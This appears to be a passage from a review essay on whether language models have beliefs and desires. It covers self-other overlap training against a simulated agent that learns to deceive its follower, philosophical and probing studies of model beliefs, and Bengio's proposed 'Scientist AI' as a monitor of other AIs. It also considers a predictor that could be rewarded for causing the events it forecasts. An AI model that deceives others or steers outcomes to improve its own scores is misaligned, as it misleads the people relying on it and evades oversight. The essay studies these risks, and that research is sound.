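Carauleanu and colleagues tested for such confusion with a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model must say where Bob thinks it is. After the overlap training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, while CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%. Scores on a general test of conversation hardly changed for Mistral and fell slightly for Gemma (from 8.81 to 8.40) and CalmeRys (from 8.96 to 8.5). So training on a few prompts about burglary did not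 destroy the models' ability to attribute a belief they did not share, perhaps because it changed the models so little. Stronger training, aimed at how a model represents users in general, would be a harder test.

The researchers also tried the method on simulated agents moving on a two-dimensional plane with two landmarks, one real and one fake. A blue agent knows which is which, and a red agent follows it. The blue agent earns extra reward when the red agent ends up at the fake landmark, so it learns to lead the red agent there first. The researchers used the blue agent's activations with the red agent out of its sight as "self", and its activations in the same situation with the red agent in view as "other". The training pushed the two sets of activations together, with an extra term to keep the blue agent's movements close to those it had learned before.

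After training, the blue agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent whose activations are the same whether or not its follower is present has learned to ignore the follower, so it heads for the real landmark. This is honest behaviour of a sort, but the agent models the follower less and does not share its states. This would also explain why the researchers could identify deceptive agents almost perfectly by their low overlap, since an agent has to react to its victim to mislead it.

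No independent replication of the language-model results seems to have appeared by late 2026. Carauleanu and colleagues called their scenarios simplified and proposed trying the method on models trained to hide their intentions. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), also inspired by simulation theory, objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers have correctly located a model's representations of self and other.

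The findings on Claude make this objection more serious. If a model's representations of emotion follow the roles of speaker and listener, the model may represent both "you" and "Bob" in a user's prompt as just people mentioned in the text. Making those two representations more alike need not bring the model's representation of itself any closer to its representation of the user. Carauleanu and colleagues suggested using the labels that mark the assistant's and the user's turns instead, which would at least target the model and the user.

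Changing the burglar story so that the model and Bob want different objects would help to show what the training does. In the original and its seven variations, they want the same object, so an honest answer and a confused one name the same room. Suppose the model wants the necklace, and Bob, who wants only an umbrella, asks where the umbrella is. An honest model would send him to the umbrella, while a model that had confused his desire with its own would send him to the necklace.

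## Whether language models have beliefs and desires of their own

The best language models can correctly answer both where Sally will look for her marble and where it really is, so they can model a belief without sharing it. It is harder to say whether they have any beliefs or desires of their own. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Several philosophers have since argued that such words may apply literally to these models.

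### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares a language model to a library, which passes on what people have written but believes none of it. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this comparison and then argue that interpretationists have good reason to reject it. In one of their examples, someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it for some facts about Lu. The model might answer that Lu is human, can read French, does research and sees students during office hours. The model's weights and training data explain this answer in principle, but nobody could use them to predict it. It is easy to predict if we suppose that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has the usual beliefs about such people.

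On their account, a good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Ascribing beliefs to a model can help us predict its answers even when it makes things up. If it falsely says that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will also say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, this explanation would fail. An interpretationist should conclude that a model this inconsistent about everything has no beliefs.

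Lederman and Mahowald also discuss names that models invent. When they asked a model for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". A library can preserve what the names in its books refer to, but no book had used this name for Robespierre. On standard theories, introducing a name requires intending to use it for someone. So either the model had such an intention, or the name doesn't refer to anyone, or the theories need revising. Lederman and Mahowald treat this as some evidence, but not proof, that models have intentions.

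*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) summarises a bolder argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. They argue that we speak literally when we say that models answer questions, and that answering a question involves intentions and beliefs, so anyone who accepts that models answer questions should accept that they have intentions and beliefs too. This argument relies too heavily on how we talk. We also say that a satnav tells us to turn left, without supposing that it intends anything. If answering does require intentions, our use of the word doesn't show that models answer questions.

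### Representations and stable behaviour

Representationalists think that whether a model has beliefs depends on its internal states as well as on how well beliefs explain its answers. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether models meet the conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. A model's activations should carry information about the world, affect what the model does, support sensible reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. They should also result from a selection process, which training arguably is.

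One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without any description of the board. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner report that changing the activations for one square changed the model's next move to suit the altered board. The model did just as well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data. However, later researchers found that it relied on many local and sometimes conflicting rules, not on one consistent way of working out the board.

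Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but they leave open whether those representations guide action as beliefs must. They see instability as the most serious problem, because a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. Two replies are possible. The first is that every conversation creates a new agent, so one wants to beat the user at chess and another wants to write the user a poem. The second is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe to achieve it. If the second is right, what the model represents as true should stay much the same while its statements vary.

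Goldstein and Levinstein also consider an objection from the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that nobody can have a belief they are unable to revise in light of evidence. The objection is that a model may be unable to revise anything because its weights stay fixed after training. However, its activations change as it reads, and it can use a correction or a new example for the rest of the conversation. By Helton's standard, the states a model forms during a conversation could therefore be beliefs even if the information in its weights is not.

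### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining new terms. A system has a "quasi-belief" or "quasi-desire" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief or desire. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers does not claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his admission that they are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat and a quasi-desire to cover it.

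Congdon objects that one prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to play a villain will immediately express the opposite values, and Congdon thinks such changeable states are better described as context-dependent predictions. Chalmers could reply that quasi-beliefs belong to whatever we are talking to in a particular conversation, and that this requires only a core of consistency. We can still predict what the villain will say by treating it as a villain. The reply works, but it also shows that the term commits us to very little. A programmer can say that a model "quasi-believes" it is writing code for Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without settling whether it believes anything.

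*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) had already proposed a similar idea for research on the internals of AI systems. Its "generalized propositional attitudes" include the states of a thermostat when it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. Chalmers wants researchers to build tools that keep a running log of such states.

### Whether a model means what it writes

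Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models' words have no meaning because models have no intention to communicate. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", what she means depends on whether she intends to talk about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This intention need not be conscious. She means the animal if a thought about the animal explains why she said it.

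They give several reasons why a model can't have such intentions. Software first breaks the text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same number whichever sense is meant. The model is trained only to predict tokens, so if it intended anything, it would be to predict the next one. And when someone asks the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, the model has no memories of either place, only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

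The point about "bat" applies only to the first step of processing. Later layers incorporate the preceding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The argument from training commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, mistaking the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Interventions also show that internal states representing places or people can explain what a model writes, which is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of an implicit intention.

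Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen also reply that words can refer because of their history. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on a bad website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. She has said something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. A model also gets its words from people who used them to refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. This is a fair answer, but it returns to the question of whether a model can have even that modest intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set out to show more, but they have shown only that fluent text does not prove that a model has it.

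### The model and its characters

On the role-play view, it is a mistake to look for the beliefs of the model as a whole. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas pointed out in 2022 that models learn from the writing of millions of people who disagree with each other, so we have no reason to expect a single set of beliefs. A model infers from the text so far what kind of person is writing and continues as that person would. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot likewise plays a character, and that any beliefs are the character's.

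They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers a series of questions about it. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player has the last reply generated again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. A person would have had one object in mind from the beginning, whereas here the character claims to have chosen something and nothing in the model corresponds to the choice. (A model that first writes out its reasoning could settle on an object there.)

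In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes for truth and tests of behaviour to study whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. A model playing Aristotle, for example, will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. Instructions, examples in the prompt and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on sample text) changed what the models said but had little effect on what they represented as true. A method designed to give a model a lasting character had more effect, most clearly on the larger model. Training that produces "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts to behave badly in general, caused a large and broad shift in what the models represented as true.

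When a user tells a model to be Aristotle, it is reasonable to compare the model to an actor who says things he doesn't believe. This also supports the idea that something more stable underlies some of the instability in what models say. The comparison fails when training changes how the model represents truth.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a chatbot's character could have beliefs. According to Keeling and Street (2026), Jonathan Birch argues that it could not, because several copies of a model may take turns producing one character's replies, so there is no single thing to have a mind. Keeling and Street maintain that characters are real patterns in Dennett's sense. Birch's objection seems weak against this view, since each copy receives the record of the conversation and continues the same pattern. A better objection is that we can also describe Sherlock Holmes in terms of beliefs,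 and he believes nothing because he doesn't exist. Unlike Holmes, though, a chatbot's character can respond to new questions that no author anticipated.

### Testing one candidate belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether a model's internal state is a belief. As Millière and Buckner summarise them, the state should usually be true (accuracy), fit logically with the model's other beliefs (coherence), be readable in the same way whatever the subject (uniformity), and guide what the model does (use). A good test case is whether a model believes that Paris is the capital of France.

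Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked models many questions of this kind, often after a false claim such as that the capital is New York. The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. To see which city was on a model's mind, so to speak, the researchers took activations from many layers and positions, inserted them into a separate run with a neutral prompt, and checked which city the model then mentioned. Their measure is

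dominance = share of layers and positions from which the model names the city

If the model names Paris for 60% of them and New York for 15%, the difference is 0.45 in favour of Paris. The table gives the median difference for two models, over 300 questions with each kind of prompt.

| Added to the question | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
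| False claim, no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False claim from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False claim, told to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| False claim, told to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both models gave the false claim more weight when it came from a better source, as a believer would. But a single sentence moved Gemma most of the way towards answering New York, which would be odd in someone who knew that the capital was Paris.

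The strongest evidence is that models use these representations when choosing an answer. When the researchers strengthened a model's representation of the answer it was not going to give, its scores moved towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Strengthening unrelated representations had no similar effect. These figures count any movement towards that answer, so they don't show how often the model changed its answer.

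There is some evidence of uniformity. The same measure worked on sentences such as "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen", where the model has to say what "it" refers to. However, the differences were much smaller, at 0.18 for Gemma and 0.12 for Llama with nothing added.

The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy because the researchers kept only questions that the models could answer correctly. They also define a belief as a representation that guides the reply, whether or not the model treats it as true. Activations that strongly represent New York could therefore mean that the model treats New York as the capital, or that it is representing the user's mistake.

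Coherence is the least certain. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A probe that marks both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true is detecting something other than truth. Coherence could be tested by strengthening New York and then asking the model where the French parliament meets. If the model had come to believe that New York was the capital, this answer should often change too. There is reason to doubt that it would, given the earlier finding that separate components control the colour a model reports and the conclusions it draws from that colour.

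By these standards, nobody has yet shown that the representation of Paris is a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for representationalists as research continues, because we can examine every part of a model but not of a person.

### Teaching a model to believe it is incapable

Psychologists often infer a person's beliefs from their reactions to many different events. In the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, a core belief such as "I am incapable" affects what people notice, how they explain what happens to them and whether they try. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to predict how training on one kind of response would affect others.

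Researchers trained ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. One version of each model learned from about 343 reactions written as if by someone who felt incapable. Other versions learned from reactions to the same situations written as if by someone who felt worthless, unlovable, capable, worthy or lovable. The reactions hardly ever named the belief. The models then took a questionnaire, written by clinicians, that gave six possible responses to each situation, one for each belief.

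The researchers looked only at kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how a person copes, what they remember and why they think something happened. Before training, the models chose the response that matched the trained belief 16.7% of the time. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points. Training on emotionally neutral replies did not have this effect, and a general tendency towards gloom or cheerfulness did not fully explain it.

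It also affected other tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the "capable" one, although its training included no factual questions. Part of the shift remained when the researchers told the models to be helpful assistants.

Other results suggest that the models had not simply acquired a belief about themselves, although we would expect a belief to spread in this way. Their judgements about other people changed by nearly as much, even for someone called Jordan who had never appeared in the training. When the researchers adjusted for how much a Llama model now favoured each response regardless of the situation, the shift fell to 6 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model had mostly come to prefer a certain kind of response, whereas we would expect someone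 who believes they are incapable to react more strongly to an exam than to an unanswered invitation.

Describing the belief in the prompt also shifted the answers, by up to 21 points, and reproduced most of the effects on other tasks. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts of this kind barely change what a model represents as true. A questionnaire may therefore be unable to distinguish a model that believes it is incapable from one that is pretending to be. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

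### Knowing itself or interpreting itself

A model that has beliefs might also be able to identify them. But a model that correctly reports its own state may only be inferring from the text what something in its position would believe, as it does with Sally. To distinguish self-knowledge from this kind of inference, researchers need cases in which the text alone doesn't give the answer.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues designed such a test. They gave a model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly one of the two answers had dominated its own activations, but didn't tell it what the numbers meant. The model then labelled new questions and was right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When the two models' labels differed, each model was also better at predicting its own labels than the other's. If both had relied only on general knowledge of how models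 respond, neither should have had this advantage.

The researchers then inserted a representation of the false answer into Gemma while it read the same words. Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Its reports therefore depend on its internal state, not only on the text. But this doesn't require a separate ability to monitor that state. Making New York more prominent may simply have made a higher number seem more fitting, and the researchers say the mechanism needs more study.

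What models say about whether they are conscious seems to depend much more on a general theory of chatbots. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found a direction in the activations of three small models that made them more likely to agree that they were conscious. Pushing the activations along it raised the models' average rating of their own minds from 2.17 to 7.04 on a scale of 0 to 10, and of chatbots in general from 2.41 to 6.95. The two ratings didn't differ significantly before or after, as we would expect if the models were rating themselves as typical chatbots.

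The push made the models attribute minds to almost everything. Their ratings for technology rose from 1.88 to 6.82, while people's average rating was 1.86. Only the ratings for humans, which were already high, stayed about the same. Because the push also made the models attribute much more mind to machines of every sort, it would be a mistake to treat the new claims as a hidden belief that the researchers had released.

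The models' scores on theory-of-mind tests did not change measurably, so how well these models reason about people's minds doesn't depend on whether they claim to have minds of their own. Kim and colleagues add, however, that the models they tried at the start of their study did worse on such tasks when kept from claiming consciousness.

### Desires

It can matter a great deal whether a system believes something or desires it. Chalmers gives the example of an AI that represents a war. Believing that the war had started would be very different from having the war as a goal.

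If desiring something means being disposed to bring it about, some systems built on language models are good candidates for having desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe characters in a simulated town called Smallville. A program records in writing what each character has seen and wants, uses a language model to turn this record into plans, and carries them out. One character's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. She met every other resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. It would be hard to explain what all these conversations had in common without mentioning the party, so the example also meets Bennett's condition for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires.

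On another theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so. If machines can't have conscious experiences, this theory implies that they have no desires, however well they plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the theory because they can imagine someone who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in doing so.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about today's agents, such as those that write software over many steps, because a user sets the goal, each session starts with a blank memory, and training may produce competing tendencies instead of a settled set of aims. The first two reasons are not very strong. An employee can want to finish a job that someone else assigned, and people with severe amnesia still want things. The third is a better reason for doubt, because a system that pursues a goal under one wording and drops it under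 another hardly seems to want it.

### Predicting a goal and pursuing it

Suppose a model reads some emails and has to predict what Priya, who wants to move a meeting to Friday, will do next. The model represents her goal, and changing that representation should change its prediction. If the model only predicts, the change should not affect anything else it does. Now suppose the model has access to the calendar and is pursuing the same goal. If it finds the calendar locked, it should try something else, such as writing to the invitees, and it should stop once the meeting is on Friday.

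The distinction between modeling desires and having them is clear for ToMnet, which predicts agents in a grid world but never acts there itself. It is less clear for a chatbot. The model predicts the next words of a character, the assistant, and other software may carry out what the assistant writes. If the model accurately predicts what someone trying to move a meeting would do, and a program then does it, the combined system pursues that goal whether or not the model inside it wants anything. We would have more reason to ascribe the goal to the model if the model still pursued it when playing characters who had no reason to.

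In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a powerful AI that only predicts. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, and may pick up people's goals by doing so. The Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did, partly by their beliefs and desires. It could help researchers, or check another AI's plans and block those too likely to cause harm. Bengio later founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

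The proposal is for a system that has a theory of mind but no desires of its own. ToMnet and the food-truck program are small-scale examples. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their result does not imply that anything with a good enough model must have goals.

One objection is that people could easily turn such a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely bring about some result and then carrying out the answer. Smallville works in much this way. Keeping the predictor free of goals would not prevent this use, so the proposal also needs rules about what people may connect the predictor to.

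A predictor could also come to influence the world because doing so makes its predictions more accurate. Imagine that it publishes the probability p that a bank will fail, and that customers react so strongly that the bank then does fail with probability p. Its average loss, in bits, is

loss = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

A forecast of 50% has an expected loss of 1 bit, and a forecast of 99% has a loss of only 0.08. Training on the results of such forecasts would therefore reward the predictor for causing a run on the bank. A forecast of 1%, which reassures everyone, would do equally well. The obvious remedies are to train only on events that the forecasts could not have affected, and to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

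It is also hard to be sure that training would produce only a predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that, given the data and the starting assumptions, there is only one correct set of probabilities. Distorting an answer to serve a goal would therefore be an error, which further training should reduce. This is an advantage over training a model to please people, since many motives could earn the same reward in that case. But a real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and a goal that rarely affected its answers might add too little error for training to remove.
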